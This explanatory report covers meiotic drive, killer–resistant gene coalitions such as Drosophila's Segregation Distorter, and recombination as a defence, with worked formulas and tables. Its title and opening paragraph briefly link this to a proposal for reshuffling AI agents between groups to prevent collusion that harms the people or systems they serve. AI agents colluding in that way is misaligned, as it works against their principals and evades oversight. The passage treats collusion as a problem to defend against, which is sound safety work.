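# Recombination as a defence against selfish gene coalitions, and reshuffling as a defence against collusion among AI agents

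## Genes, recombination and the argument in outline

Genetic recombination forms new combinations of the gene variants that a sexually reproducing organism received from its two parents. Biologists have proposed several explanations of why it exists. One is that it defends against genes that spread by biasing the production of eggs and sperm in their own favour, at a cost to the organism. These genes often need a partner elsewhere on the chromosome to do this, and recombination keeps separating the partners. *Genetic scrambling as a defence against meiotic drive* (Haig and Grafen, 1991) presents this as a new argument for the function of recombination. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) proposes much the same remedy for AI agents, shuffling them at random between groups to prevent collusion (cooperation that serves the agents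 and harms the people or the system they work for). It bases the proposal on human practice against cartels and corruption rather than on genetics.

### Chromosomes, gametes and fair segregation

A chromosome is a long molecule of DNA. A locus is a place on it where a particular gene or DNA sequence sits, and alleles are the alternative versions of a gene that occur at a locus. Most animals and plants carry their chromosomes in pairs, one from each parent; humans have 23 pairs. An individual therefore has two alleles at nearly every locus. It is a heterozygote at a locus if the two alleles differ and a homozygote if they are the same. A haplotype is a set of alleles at several loci on the same chromosome.

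Eggs and sperm, or gametes, hold only one chromosome of each pair and are produced by cell divisions called meiosis. Under Mendel's rule of fair segregation, half of a heterozygote's gametes carry one allele and half carry the other. Sandler and Novitski (1957), in *Meiotic drive as an evolutionary force*, pointed out that without this equality, allele frequencies would not hold steady from one generation to the next.

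Fair segregation also limits how an allele can become common. If every allele enters half of its carrier's gametes, then, chance aside, an allele can leave extra copies only by being in individuals that have more surviving offspring than others. What benefits the allele then largely coincides with what benefits the organism.

### Crossing over and the decay of associations

During meiosis, the two chromosomes of a pair line up and exchange matching segments, a process called crossing over. Suppose someone inherited a chromosome with alleles A and B from one parent and a chromosome with a and b from the other. Without a crossover between the two loci, this person's gametes carry either AB or ab. A crossover there produces some gametes with Ab or aB, combinations that neither parent supplied.

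The recombination fraction, r, is the share of gametes in which two loci carry a new combination of alleles. It runs from 0, for loci that are always inherited together, to 1/2. Loci on different chromosomes have r = 1/2, because each pair of chromosomes is sorted into gametes independently of the others. For loci on the same chromosome, r grows with the distance between them; in humans, loci a million DNA letters apart have very roughly r = 0.01. If the loci are far apart on a long chromosome, r gets close to 1/2, since a second crossover between them can undo the effect of the first. Loci are linked if r is below 1/2 and unlinked if it equals 1/2. The value of r can differ between the sexes of one species. Male fruit flies of the genus *Drosophila*, for example, have no crossing over, so they pass on every chromosome whole.

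Linkage describes where loci sit, whereas linkage disequilibrium (LD) measures whether their alleles occur together in a population more or less often than expected by chance. It is the frequency of a haplotype minus the frequency that chance would give. If 30% of chromosomes carry allele A and 20% carry allele B, chance would put both on 6% of them. If 16% carry both, the LD is 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10.

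Recombination erodes this excess at a rate that is easy to derive. In each generation a fraction 1−r of gametes carry the two loci in the combination in which a parent received them, so A and B are as strongly associated there as before. In the remaining fraction r, the two alleles come from different parental chromosomes, and if mating is random they occur together only as often as chance dictates. The excess therefore shrinks by the factor 1−r every generation, and after t generations

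LD(t) = (1−r)^t × LD(0).

In the example, after five generations with r = 0.5 the share of chromosomes with both alleles has fallen from 16% to 6.3%, almost the chance level. With r = 0.01 it is still 15.5%. The share of the original association that survives looks like this:

| r | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 3% | 0.1% | practically none |
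| 0.1 | 90% | 59% | 35% | under 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 95% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 90% |

Geneticists use the same formula to locate disease genes. *Linkage disequilibrium measures for fine-scale mapping of disease loci are revisited* applies it to a disease allele that arose on a chromosome with a particular marker allele. The more of the original association remains, the closer the marker probably is to the disease gene. The formula assumes a large population, random mating and no selection. Selection or biased transmission that favours a combination of alleles can rebuild the association while recombination breaks it down, and most of the argument about selfish genes depends on which is faster.

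### Meiotic drive

Fair segregation has exceptions. Sandler and Novitski wrote in the 1950s that geneticists were finding more and more heterozygotes whose two kinds of gamete were not equally common. According to *Mechanisms of meiotic drive* (Zimmering, Sandler and Nicoletti, 1970), Sandler and Novitski defined meiotic drive as any alteration of normal meiosis that leaves a heterozygote with an excess of one type among its working gametes. Later writers also use the term when the damage happens after meiosis, for instance when half of the sperm form normally and then fail. In this report, meiotic drive means the transmission of an allele or chromosome to more than half of a carrier's working gametes, and a driver is an allele transmitted in this way.

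A driver can spread even though it harms the organisms that carry it. When the driver is rare, nearly all its copies are in heterozygotes. An ordinary allele gets into 50% of a heterozygote's gametes. If the driver gets into 95%, and its carriers have 20% fewer offspring than everyone else, its frequency is multiplied each generation by (0.95/0.5) × 0.8 = 1.52. A rare driver would still spread with any reduction in offspring below about 47%. If it drove only in males, as many drivers do, the limit would be about 31%. Such drivers occur in nature. In *An X-linked meiotic drive allele has strong, recessive fitness costs*, Larner, Price and colleagues (2019) studied one in the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* that, among females, mainly harms those with two copies.

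Once the driver is common, its fate depends on how that cost compares with the drive. Suppose a weak driver enters 52.5% of a heterozygote's gametes, does no harm in a single copy, and reduces a homozygote's fitness by 10%. It spreads until it makes up half of all alleles at its locus, when enough of its copies are in homozygotes for the losses to cancel the gain from drive. A quarter of the population then carries two copies, and average fitness is 2.5% lower than before the driver spread. If the cost to homozygotes had been under 5%, the driver would have replaced the other allele completely.

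*Games in Tetrads* (Haig, 2010) models the contest between the two alleles as a game. A driver paired with the ordinary allele gains and the ordinary allele loses, while two drivers paired together both lose. If the ordinary allele loses more when paired with a driver than a driver loses when paired with another driver, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had cheated. The driver then takes over the whole population. Drivers are now paired only with other drivers, so the gain disappears and the loss remains. If the ordinary allele instead loses less than a driver does in these pairings, both alleles persist.

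### The parliament of genes

Evolutionary biologists often say that a gene has an interest in some outcome. This is shorthand for saying that the outcome leaves more copies of an allele in later generations. Natural selection tends to make alleles that bring about such outcomes more common, though the alleles have no foresight. In this sense, one can ask which genes gain and which lose when a driver spreads.

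In a heterozygote with a driver on one copy of a chromosome, alleles close to the driver on that copy also gain, because they enter the same gametes. The review *Segregation distorters* describes this as indirect drive through hitchhiking, and notes that it can lead to a whole haplotype that drives as a unit. Alleles at the matching positions on the other copy lose heavily, because they are in the gametes that the driver displaces.

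An allele on any other chromosome, by contrast, gains no extra transmission from drive, because independent assortment puts it into half of the gametes that carry the driver and half of those that do not. Yet drive places it in driver-carrying offspring more often than fair segregation would, and those offspring are on average less fit.

They are also the great majority. If human chromosomes were all the same size, 22 of every 23 genes would sit on a different chromosome from any given driver. With only three equal chromosomes, it would be two in three. Egbert Leigh had this majority in mind when he wrote in 1971 of a parliament of genes, in which each gene follows its own interest, but when one profits at the expense of the rest, the others have a common interest in stopping it.

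As Leigh meant it, the parliament of genes explains why suppressors evolve. A suppressor is an allele that restores fair transmission by blocking a driver. A mutation at any of thousands of loci might happen to do this, and selection would favour it wherever it occurred. *Why is Mendelian segregation so exact* (Crow, 1991) reports that mathematical models support this reasoning, since unlinked genes that shift transmission back towards Mendel's ratio always increase in frequency. The genes of the majority need not coordinate or give anything up for one another, although the image is easily stretched to imply that they do. Recombination contributes only indirectly, by making most genes independent of any one driver and so creating the majority.

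### Four premises

The argument that recombination itself is a defence goes a step further. It can be set out in four premises:

1. Exploiting the rest of the genome often takes alleles at several loci acting together.
2. Those alleles share an interest only while the same gametes carry them.
3. Recombination separates them faster than drive can reward them.
4. Genes elsewhere in the genome bear the cost of drive without its gain, so selection on them favours more recombination.

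The arithmetic above treated a driver as a single allele. Haig calls this a simplification for the classical drive systems, in which a killer allele at one locus disables gametes that carry a sensitive allele at a second, linked locus but spares those that carry a resistant one. The best-known example is the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*'s *Segregation Distorter*, which Crow says depends on three closely linked components. Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025), in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, describe it as a "selfish coadapted gene complex". More generally, a selfish coalition is a group of alleles at two or more loci that together gain transmission at the expense of the rest of the genome. The first premise is that such coalitions are common among genes that cheat, though some genes may cheat alone.

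The second premise applies the reasoning about neighbours and strangers to the coalition's own members. In *Modifier theory of meiotic drive*, Hartl (1975) worked out what happens to a rare allele that strengthens an existing driver when two copies of the driver are lethal. The strengthening allele spreads if it is linked tightly enough to the driver and disappears if the linkage is loose enough. Its effect on the driver is the same in both cases, and only its chance of being inherited with the driver differs. If it is separated from the driver too often, it is in effect like any other gene that is harmed by the driver's success.

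The third premise compares how fast drive spreads alleles with how fast recombination separates them. Even perfect drive, which puts an allele into all of a heterozygote's gametes instead of half, can at most double a rare allele's frequency in a generation. Recombination separates a coalition's members in a fraction r of cases each generation when the partner chromosome carries different alleles. That fraction might be 1/2 for members far apart and 0.001 for members close together. Whether the premise holds for a given coalition therefore depends on how far apart its members are and how strongly they drive.

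Together, these three premises would show that recombination protects genomes, whatever its origin, but they don't explain why any organism should have much of it. To explain that, Haig and Grafen needed the fourth premise, which concerns recombination modifiers, genes that change how often other loci recombine. In their model, genes that increase crossing over gain by breaking up drive systems, because this reduces the fitness loss that drive causes in their carriers. Leigh's majority therefore has a second kind of remedy besides suppressors. A suppressor typically works only against a specific driver, whereas extra crossing over along a stretch of chromosome would weaken any coalition with members on either side of it, including coalitions that had not yet arisen.

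## A killer gene, its partner, and how recombination separates them

The simplest selfish coalition has two members, a killer allele at one locus and a resistant allele at a second, the target locus. Each can occur without the other, so a chromosome can have any of four haplotypes. How well each haplotype does is relevant to the second premise, that partners share an interest only while the same gametes carry them. The third premise depends on the recombination fraction above which the coalition fails to spread, which simple arithmetic gives.

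### The four haplotypes

A killer allele acts on all the sperm a male makes, including those that did not inherit it. Whether a sperm dies depends on its allele at the target locus. In the table, an ordinary chromosome has no killer and a sensitive target, as nearly all chromosomes do before a killer spreads.

| Haplotype | Opposite an ordinary chromosome | Opposite a killer-resistant chromosome |
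|---|---|---|
| Killer, resistant | Rival sperm die; it enters more than half of the working sperm | No sperm die; half |
| Killer, sensitive ("suicide") | Both kinds of sperm die at the same rate; half of the survivors | Its own sperm die; less than half |
| Non-killer, resistant ("neutral") | No sperm die; half | No sperm die; half |
| Non-killer, sensitive (ordinary) | No sperm die; half | Its own sperm die; less than half |

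The names "suicide" and "neutral" come from *Selfing Promotes Spread and Introgression of Segregation Distorters in Hermaphroditic Plants* (Wang, Planche and colleagues, 2024), which models pollen killers. A suicide haplotype gains nothing from killing. When it is paired with an ordinary chromosome, it destroys gametes carrying either chromosome equally often, so the male loses much of his sperm but the ratio between the two chromosomes doesn't change. If the other chromosome is resistant, only the gametes that carry the killer die.

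Resistance alone has no advantage either when killers are absent, because nothing attacks the sensitive sperm. If resistance also reduces fitness, it becomes rarer. Once killers are common, a neutral chromosome avoids losses that an ordinary one suffers, without harming other sperm.

The killer allele promotes its own transmission only indirectly. Killing sensitive sperm favours any chromosome that carries the resistant allele, and the killer becomes more common, as Haig puts it, by genetic hitchhiking on the same haplotype. If a crossover between the two loci separates the killer from the resistant allele, the killer loses this benefit, because killing sensitive sperm then favours a different chromosome.

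### The parts of *Segregation Distorter*

*Meiotic drive in natural populations of Drosophila melanogaster* (1959) was the first paper to describe the fruit fly's *Segregation Distorter* (SD). It described SD as a single locus on the second chromosome, where heterozygous males passed on the SD allele far more often than the normal one. Later work found that SD consists of several loci.

The killer gene, *Sd*, is an incomplete extra copy of *RanGAP*, a gene whose protein helps control the movement of other proteins into the cell nucleus. *Sd* makes a shorter version of this protein, which still works as an enzyme but collects inside the nucleus instead of staying outside. Gingell and McLean (2020), in *A Protamine Knockdown Mimics the Function of Sd in Drosophila melanogaster*, describe how the misplaced protein traps a molecule called Ran in the nucleus, which disrupts the import of proteins,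 and how a late step in making sperm then fails. In that step, proteins called protamines normally enter the nucleus and replace the histones, around which DNA is wound in most cells. Without this exchange, the DNA does not condense properly.

The failure affects only sperm that receive a sensitive allele of the target, *Responder* (*Rsp*) (Temin, Powers and colleagues, 1991, *Segregation distortion in Drosophila melanogaster*). *Responder* is a block of satellite DNA, a short sequence of about 120 DNA letters repeated many times. It lies close to the centromere, the part of a chromosome by which a dividing cell pulls it to one side. The more copies of the sequence a chromosome has, the more vulnerable it is. Edvalson, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Disruption of small RNAs and mechanistic variation in Segregation Distorter*, put insensitive chromosomes at under 100 copies, sensitive ones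 at roughly 300 to 1,500, and "super sensitive" ones above about 2,000. These boundaries are approximate; Presgraves, Gérard and colleagues (2009), in *Large-Scale Selective Sweep among Segregation Distorter Chromosomes in African Populations of Drosophila*, counted chromosomes with up to 300 copies as insensitive.

Flies with SD have only about 20 copies of the *Responder* repeat, according to Navarro-Dominguez, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Epistatic selection on a selfish Segregation Distorter supergene*. The killer's partner is therefore the near-absence of its target, rather than an antidote produced by a gene. This makes resistance easy to acquire, since any chromosome that loses most of its repeats becomes resistant. Ganetzky (1977), in *On the components of Segregation Distortion in Drosophila melanogaster*, confirmed this by using X-rays to delete *Responder* from a chromosome,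 which made the chromosome insensitive to the killer.

Nobody yet knows why a long block of repeats makes a sperm vulnerable to *Sd*. Edvalson and colleagues studied small RNA molecules copied from the *Responder* repeats. In testes with one type of SD chromosome, *SD-Mad*, these molecules were about half as abundant as in a comparison strain with a similar number of repeats, and raising the activity of *Responder* weakened the drive. Neither result held for a second type, *SD-5*, so chromosomes with the same killer gene may kill sperm in different ways.

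### Taking the coalition apart

Hartl (1974) used recombination to separate *Sd* from *Responder* and tested them in different arrangements. When one chromosome carried both the killer and a resistant *Responder*, and the other carried neither, 89–90% of the offspring inherited the killer. When the killer was on a chromosome with a sensitive *Responder*, and the other chromosome was resistant but had no killer, only 10–20% did.

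Both kinds of male had one killer allele and one resistant allele, and differed only in whether the two were on the same chromosome. In both, the resistant chromosome was passed on more often than its counterpart, by roughly the same margin. The killer allele was therefore passed on more often than its alternative only when it was on the resistant chromosome. This strongly supports the second premise.

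The evidence for the first premise, that cheating often takes several loci, comes from experiments that delete or insert DNA. Ganetzky found that an SD chromosome no longer distorted transmission after X-rays had deleted *Sd*. Edvalson and colleagues used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to cut the extra copy of *RanGAP* out of *SD-Mad*, leaving the rest of the chromosome intact, and transmission fell from nearly complete to 54%. In *Functional identification of the Segregation Distorter locus of Drosophila melanogaster by germline transformation*, McLean, Powers and Ganetzky (1994) inserted DNA containing the duplication into flies that lacked it. The inserted DNA caused full distortion, but only in a suitable genetic background.

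Some versions of SD need more than two members. Navarro-Dominguez and colleagues studied *SD-Mal*, the most common version in Africa, which also has a pair of overlapping inversions further along the chromosome. They let *SD-Mal* recombine with a normal chromosome and measured how often males passed on the recombinant chromosomes. Those that kept both *Sd* and the inverted region went to 96–98% of the offspring, after correcting for differences in survival. Those that kept *Sd* but lost the inverted region went to 51%, which is ordinary Mendelian segregation. At least one essential helper must therefore lie in or very near the inverted region, but it has not yet been identified.

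Ganetzky discovered another component, *Enhancer of SD*, which strengthens the drive. It can also act as the killer itself, as Temin and colleagues report that two doses can cause significant distortion even without *Sd*. Like *Sd*, it acts on sensitive *Responder* alleles, so it too needs a resistant partner.

Coalitions of several genes are also common outside flies. Wang and colleagues write that the drivers whose genes biologists have identified typically consist of two or more closely linked genes, often one for a toxin and one for an antidote. Some drivers are single genes, and the calculation below does not apply to them.

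### How much recombination a killer can survive

Suppose that nearly every chromosome in a large population is ordinary and that a haplotype carrying both the killer allele and the resistant allele has just appeared. While it is rare, almost every copy is paired with an ordinary chromosome. Let r be the recombination fraction between the two loci, and let d be the share of a carrier's sensitive gametes that die. The carrier's gametes are as follows.

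| Gamete | Share before killing | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Killer, resistant | (1−r)/2 | (1−r)/2 |
| Killer, sensitive | r/2 | r(1−d)/2 |
| Non-killer, resistant | r/2 | r/2 |
| Non-killer, sensitive | (1−r)/2 | (1−r)(1−d)/2 |
| All gametes | 1 | 1 − d/2 |

Half of all gametes are sensitive whatever r is, so the total that survives is always 1 − d/2. Among the survivors, the share with the complete coalition is (1−r)/2 divided by 1 − d/2. Fair segregation without recombination would have given 1/2. The coalition's frequency therefore changes each generation by the factor (1−r)/(1−d/2), reduced by whatever its carriers lose in offspring. If they have a fraction h fewer offspring than other individuals, the haplotype spreads when

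(1−h)(1−r) > 1 − d/2.

If a killer destroys 80% of sensitive gametes and reduces its carriers' offspring by 20% (d = 0.8 and h = 0.2), the condition becomes 0.8 × (1−r) > 0.6, which requires r below 0.25. The haplotype grows by 20% a generation at r = 0.1 and by about 7% at r = 0.2, but shrinks by about 7% at r = 0.3.

This calculation does not include recombination that reunites the separated partners. That can happen only in an individual that has a suicide haplotype on one chromosome and a neutral haplotype on the other, and there are almost no such individuals while both haplotypes are rare. Meanwhile, the suicide haplotype is mostly paired with ordinary chromosomes, where it has no transmission advantage and still reduces fitness. The neutral haplotype stays at roughly the same frequency.

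The formula assumes that mating is random, resistant gametes suffer no damage, and no suppressors are present. It also assumes that the killer drives in both sexes, with the same r and h in each. It describes only the start, before killers begin to meet one another and before neutral chromosomes become common.

The most important assumption is that gametes are in excess. A male who loses 40% of his sperm can still father a full family if he made far more than he needed, because the surviving sperm fertilise the eggs that the dead sperm would have. If his offspring fell in proportion to his sperm, he would lose at least d/2 of them. The left side of the condition could then not exceed the right even at r = 0, and no killer of this kind would spread. *Population dynamics of sperm and pollen killers* (Hartl, 1972) models the trade-off between lost fertility and gained transmission. This trade-off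 applies to SD, because its carriers produce fewer sperm, as Presgraves and colleagues note.

### Killing in one sex only

Eggs are seldom in such excess, and most known killers act on sperm or pollen. SD has no effect on transmission by females. A coalition that drives only in males gets the benefit in half of its carriers, but crossing over can break it up in the other half as well. With the same r and h in both sexes, its growth factor is the average of the two:

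(1−h)(1−r) × ½[1 + 1/(1−d/2)].

With d = 0.8, the bracketed average is 1.33, compared with 1.67 if drive occurred in both sexes. If h = 0.2 as well, the upper limit on r falls from 0.25 to about 0.06. If h applies only to males, the limit is about 0.14. The table gives the limit for other combinations.

| Sensitive gametes killed (d) | Cost to carriers (h) | Limit on r, drive in both sexes | Limit on r, drive in one sex |
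|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 20% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| 80% | none | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 40% | none | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 40% | 20% | cannot spread | cannot spread |

Fruit flies are again a special case because their males have no crossing over, so recombination cannot break up SD in the sex in which it drives. CSHL Press' *Segregation Distorter*, a note accompanying an evolution textbook, places *Sd* about one map unit from the centromere and *Responder* very close to the centromere on the other side, so r is roughly 0.01 in females. With 90% transmission by males and no other disadvantages, SD would grow by 40% a generation without recombination and by 39.5% with recombination at this rate.

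The haplotype could still spread if the loci were much further apart. If they were at opposite ends of the chromosome, with r = 0.5 in females and still 0 in males, the haplotype would grow by 15% a generation before any loss of offspring. It would spread if its carriers lost less than about 13% of their offspring. If the loci were on separate chromosomes, they would assort independently in males too, and the combination would fail to spread.

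### Comparison with published models

Frank (1991), in *Divergence of Meiotic Drive-Suppression Systems as an Explanation for Sex-Biased Hybrid Sterility*, sums up the theory of the 1970s and 1980s by saying that a distorter can spread only when closely linked to an immune allele at the responder locus. This is a sound rule of thumb, especially for drive in one sex, but how close the linkage must be depends on d and h.

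In one of the models Frank cites, published by Prout and colleagues in 1973, the second locus controls how strong the drive is, whereas *Responder* determines which gametes are vulnerable. Thomson (1976), in *Population genetics of modifiers of meiotic drive*, calls it the first formal treatment of drive with such a locus. Prout and colleagues solved the simple case in which drive is maximal unless suppressed, and found one equilibrium at which the alleles coexist, in linkage disequilibrium. Thomson's more general version has up to three such equilibria. Some of those with linkage disequilibrium can be stable when linkage is loose and unstable when it is tight, the reverse of what geneticists usually expect of two-locus systems. The claim that tighter linkage helps the driver therefore applies to whether a killer-resistant pair can invade, but not to every two-locus model or to everything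 that happens after invasion.

Charlesworth and Hartl (1978), in *Population Dynamics of the Segregation Distorter Polymorphism of Drosophila melanogaster*, modelled *Sd* and *Responder* specifically. They found, in agreement with the formula, that SD can establish itself only if the two loci are linked tightly enough. They also followed the haplotype frequencies beyond the initial spread, which usually oscillated strongly before reaching equilibrium. Their model predicted the make-up of natural and laboratory populations well, provided they restricted the fertility of certain genotypes.

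Why the swings? A likely reason is the neutral haplotype. Every crossover that breaks up a coalition in a carrier also puts resistance on a chromosome without a killer, and as these chromosomes build up, the killer has fewer victims. The formula extends easily to this. Let a share q of the other chromosomes be neutral. Opposite them the killer-resistant haplotype has no drive and still pays its cost. For d = 0.8, h = 0.2, r = 0.05 and drive in both sexes, it spreads only if

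1.27 × (1−q) + 0.8 × q > 1,

that is, if fewer than about 57% of chromosomes are neutral. Above that the killer declines. If resistance has a cost, sensitive chromosomes can then recover, and the killer has victims again.

In one model run by Wang and colleagues, recombination eliminated the killer. The run started with killer-resistant haplotypes at 10% and sensitive ones at 90%, with complete killing, almost no self-fertilization and r = 0.1. Neutral haplotypes formed and spread while the killer declined, leaving the population with a mixture of neutral and sensitive chromosomes. With r = 0, the killer took over.

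Their threshold for the killer to increase from 10% was an r of about 0.05, far below the 0.33 in the table for complete killing in one sex with no fitness penalty. The formula gives a higher threshold because it assumes that surviving gametes replace dead ones from the same parent. In an outcrossing plant, most pollen joins a common pool, so pollen from any plant can replace the dead grains. When killers make up 10% of chromosomes, 18% of plants are heterozygotes that lose half their pollen, so the pool shrinks by 9%. Each surviving grain then has about a 10% better chance of fertilizing an ovule, which is a 5% advantage when averaged over pollen and ovules. Recombination takes away about 0.9r, which cancels that advantage when r is just above 0.05.

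This advantage nearly vanishes when killers are rare, because they barely change the pool, while recombination still separates them from their partners at the same rate. Wang and colleagues found that when r was 0.01 or more, a killer starting at a frequency of 0.1% could increase only if plants self-fertilized at a rate above about 19%. Self-fertilization helps the killer in two ways. Pollen competes more with other pollen from the same flower, which is closer to what the formula assumes. Inbred plants also more often have two copies of the same haplotype, and crossing over between identical copies doesn't separate the killer from its partner.

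The formula assumes that the coalition has already formed, but a new killer mutation must also arise on a resistant chromosome, because on a sensitive one it creates a suicide haplotype. It is likely to arise on a resistant chromosome only where such chromosomes are common, which leaves fewer victims. Wang and colleagues infer that killers of this kind seldom spread from new mutations. They think the killers more likely enter a population at moderate frequency when two populations interbreed.

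SD also seems to have started from a mutation, although its drive does not depend on a common pool of sperm in the same way. Larracuente (2012), in *The Selfish Segregation Distorter Gene Complex of Drosophila melanogaster*, reports that the *Sd* duplication is recent and the *Responder* satellite considerably older, so the target existed before the killer. Recombination could even have helped the coalition form. In a female with a suicide haplotype opposite a neutral one, a crossover puts the killer and resistance on the same chromosome. Such crossovers are rare when the loci are close, but one is enough to form the coalition.

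### A filter and not a bar

If killing carries no fitness penalty, the condition for drive in both sexes reduces to r < d/2. A perfect killer then spreads at any r below 1/2, so only free recombination stops it. A killer that destroys 10% of sensitive gametes needs r below 0.05. The third premise, that recombination separates partners faster than they can benefit from drive, therefore holds for coalitions that are weak, carry a large fitness penalty or have members far apart, but strong coalitions with little fitness penalty spread even when their members are well separated on the chromosome.

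Natural SD chromosomes show both processes. Navarro-Dominguez and colleagues examined 204 second chromosomes from Zambia. Three carried *Sd* together with the *SD-Mal* inversions, three carried *Sd* without them, and none carried the inversions alone. Recombination evidently breaks up this coalition, since half of the *Sd* copies had lost the inversions, which *SD-Mal* needs to drive. Yet *Sd* and the inversions occurred together far more often than expected by chance. Assuming a recombination rate (r) of about 0.025, averaged over the sexes, the researchers calculated that without selection this association would halve in about 28 generations, or less than three years, and become negligible within 100 generations. They concluded that strong selection for the combination keeps restoring it.

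Known killers tend to sit close to their partners, often in regions with little crossing over. Many pairs of incompatible genes may come together when populations interbreed, but most are too far apart to spread, so the pairs that become common enough to notice are those that happened to be close together. Wang and colleagues consider this explanation simpler and more likely than the alternative, that killers cause recombination to fall.

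## Why the rest of the genome should favour more recombination

The fourth premise is that drive harms genes elsewhere in the genome without benefiting them, so alleles there that raise recombination should spread. Whether they do depends on small differences in fitness, which are easiest to follow in the weak driver described earlier. That driver enters 52.5% of a heterozygote's gametes, does no harm in a single copy and lowers a homozygote's fitness by 10%. Its frequency settles at 50%.

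### What drive costs an unlinked gene

In a parent heterozygous for this driver, an allele on another chromosome enters half of the gametes whatever the driver does, but 52.5% of those gametes also contain the driver. An offspring that gets the driver from this parent has an even chance of getting a second copy from the other parent, so on average it loses 5% of its fitness. An offspring that gets the ordinary allele loses nothing. The unlinked allele therefore ends up in offspring with an average fitness of 1 − 0.525 × 0.05 = 0.97375.

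If the unlinked allele is a suppressor that restores fair segregation, only half of the gametes that carry it contain the driver, and the average rises by 0.00125 to 0.975. Since half of all individuals are heterozygous for the driver, the gain averaged over everyone who might carry the suppressor is half that, 0.000625.

Some of the gain carries over to later generations. Copies of the suppressor now occur with the driver slightly less often than chance would give, which is a negative linkage disequilibrium. Half of any association between unlinked loci survives each generation, so while new association keeps forming, the total builds up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., or twice the amount formed in one generation. The suppressor's advantage therefore approaches 0.00125, or an eighth of one per cent per generation. Veller (2022), in *Mendel's First Law*, gives the general formula. If the driver has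 frequency p, enters a share (1+δ)/2 of a heterozygote's gametes and costs homozygotes a fraction s of their fitness, an unlinked suppressor has an advantage of about

2p²(1−p)δs.

Here δ = 0.05, s = 0.1 and p = δ/s = 0.5.

The suppressor spreads because its copies end up in slightly fitter descendants than copies of the alternative allele at its locus do. The population also benefits, but that benefit is not why the suppressor spreads.

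### From blocking drive to breaking it up

A recombination modifier can get the same kind of advantage without blocking anything. If a parent has the killer and resistant alleles on one chromosome and ordinary alleles on the other, the gamete table in the previous section gives the killer's share of the surviving gametes as (1−rd)/(2−d). The excess over one half is proportional to 1−2r. With d = 0.8, the killer is in 83% of surviving gametes at r = 0, 77% at r = 0.1 and 50% at r = 0.5. An allele that raises r therefore reduces the share of offspring that receive the killer, and if it is unlinked, half of those offspring inherit it.

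Haig summarises the argument he and Grafen made in 1991. At a stable polymorphism, where driver and ordinary alleles persist together, the haplotype carrying both the killer and resistance to it gains in heterozygotes, and the lower fitness of its homozygotes balances that gain. Unlinked genes share the loss of fitness but not the gain. Selection favours a modifier that separates the killer from resistance, because the modifier is then more likely to be in fit individuals in later generations.

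Extra crossing over saves no sperm, unlike a suppressor that disarms the killer, because the share of sperm that the killer disables does not depend on r. Úbeda and Haig (2005), in *On the Evolutionary Stability of Mendelian Segregation*, suggest that saving sperm could be a direct benefit where the sperm of several males compete, because males whose sperm segregate fairly would be more fertile. A recombination modifier gains only indirectly, by avoiding the driver.

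The central result is older than Haig and Grafen's paper. Brandvain and Coop (2011), in *Scrambling eggs*, credit it to Thomson and Feldman, who showed in 1974 that unlinked modifiers can spread by increasing recombination when drive is costly. Haig and Grafen used it to explain why recombination exists, hypothesising that new drive systems continually arise. Their second argument concerned uncertainty over partners during meiosis.

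According to Úbeda and Haig, Ilan Eshel showed in 1985 that an unlinked mutation which reduces drive always increases in frequency when it first appears, and one that strengthens drive always declines. Fair segregation is therefore stable against every unlinked gene that might disturb it. Work in the 1970s had shown, however, that a linked modifier can invade a population with fair segregation by biasing transmission towards whichever allele it sits beside.

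Brandvain and Coop derived an equation that makes the role of linkage disequilibrium explicit. They modelled a driver that a crossover between it and the centromere can disable. For a driver that harms only homozygotes and acts in both sexes, their equation for an unlinked modifier reduces to

change in the modifier's frequency = −LD × ps / (mean fitness),

where LD is the association between modifier and driver. A modifier with no association to the driver stays where it is, and one that occurs with the driver less often than chance increases. The modifier also creates this association by itself. Starting from LD = 0, one generation in which it weakens drive is enough to make LD negative. It then hitchhikes with the fitter, non-driving allele, and in the authors' words "arranges a ride for itself".

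### Genes on the driver's own chromosome

Close to the driver, an allele on the driver's copy of the chromosome gains by reducing recombination, because it is then transmitted with the intact coalition, while an allele at the same locus on the ordinary copy gains by increasing recombination. Brandvain and Coop found that both kinds of modifier can spread under tight linkage if they arise on the copy where they are favoured. Inversions are an extreme case of modifiers that reduce recombination, and Haig describes the outcome as a race between inversions that hold the coalition together and unlinked modifiers that break it up.

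Opposition to a selfish chromosome therefore comes from the other chromosomes and also from genes close to the driver's locus on the ordinary copy of the same chromosome, which gain by stopping it too. To find out how much these nearby genes contribute to suppressing drive, Veller calculated the probability that a new suppressor becomes established. Most new mutations, even helpful ones, disappear by chance while they are rare. A suppressor's probability of becoming established is roughly twice its advantage.

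For a suppressor tightly linked to the driver's locus, that advantage depends on which allele the mutation arises beside. A suppressor that arises beside the driver is almost certain to disappear, because its chromosome still has the driver's harmful effect on fitness but no longer drives. One that arises beside the ordinary allele does very well. At the equilibrium in the example, ordinary alleles are in individuals about 2.5% fitter than average, but drive in heterozygotes exactly cancels this gain. An ordinary allele with a suppressor next to it keeps the whole 2.5%.

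| Where the suppressor arises | Advantage per generation | Probability of becoming established |
|---|---|---|
| Tightly linked, beside the driver | None | Practically 0 |
| Tightly linked, beside the ordinary allele | 2.5% | 0.05 |
| Tightly linked, average of the two | | 0.025 |
| Unlinked | 0.125% | 0.0025 |

About one in 40 tightly linked suppressors becomes established, compared with one in 400 unlinked ones. Veller confirmed this pattern by simulating populations of 10,000. The ratio of the unlinked probability to the linked one is 2δ, here 0.1. It does not depend on s, because a more harmful driver increases the advantage of both kinds of suppressor by the same factor. This is surprising if one thinks of unlinked genes as defending the organism's fitness. A stronger driver helps unlinked suppressors more, because suppressing it creates a larger association with the ordinary allele.

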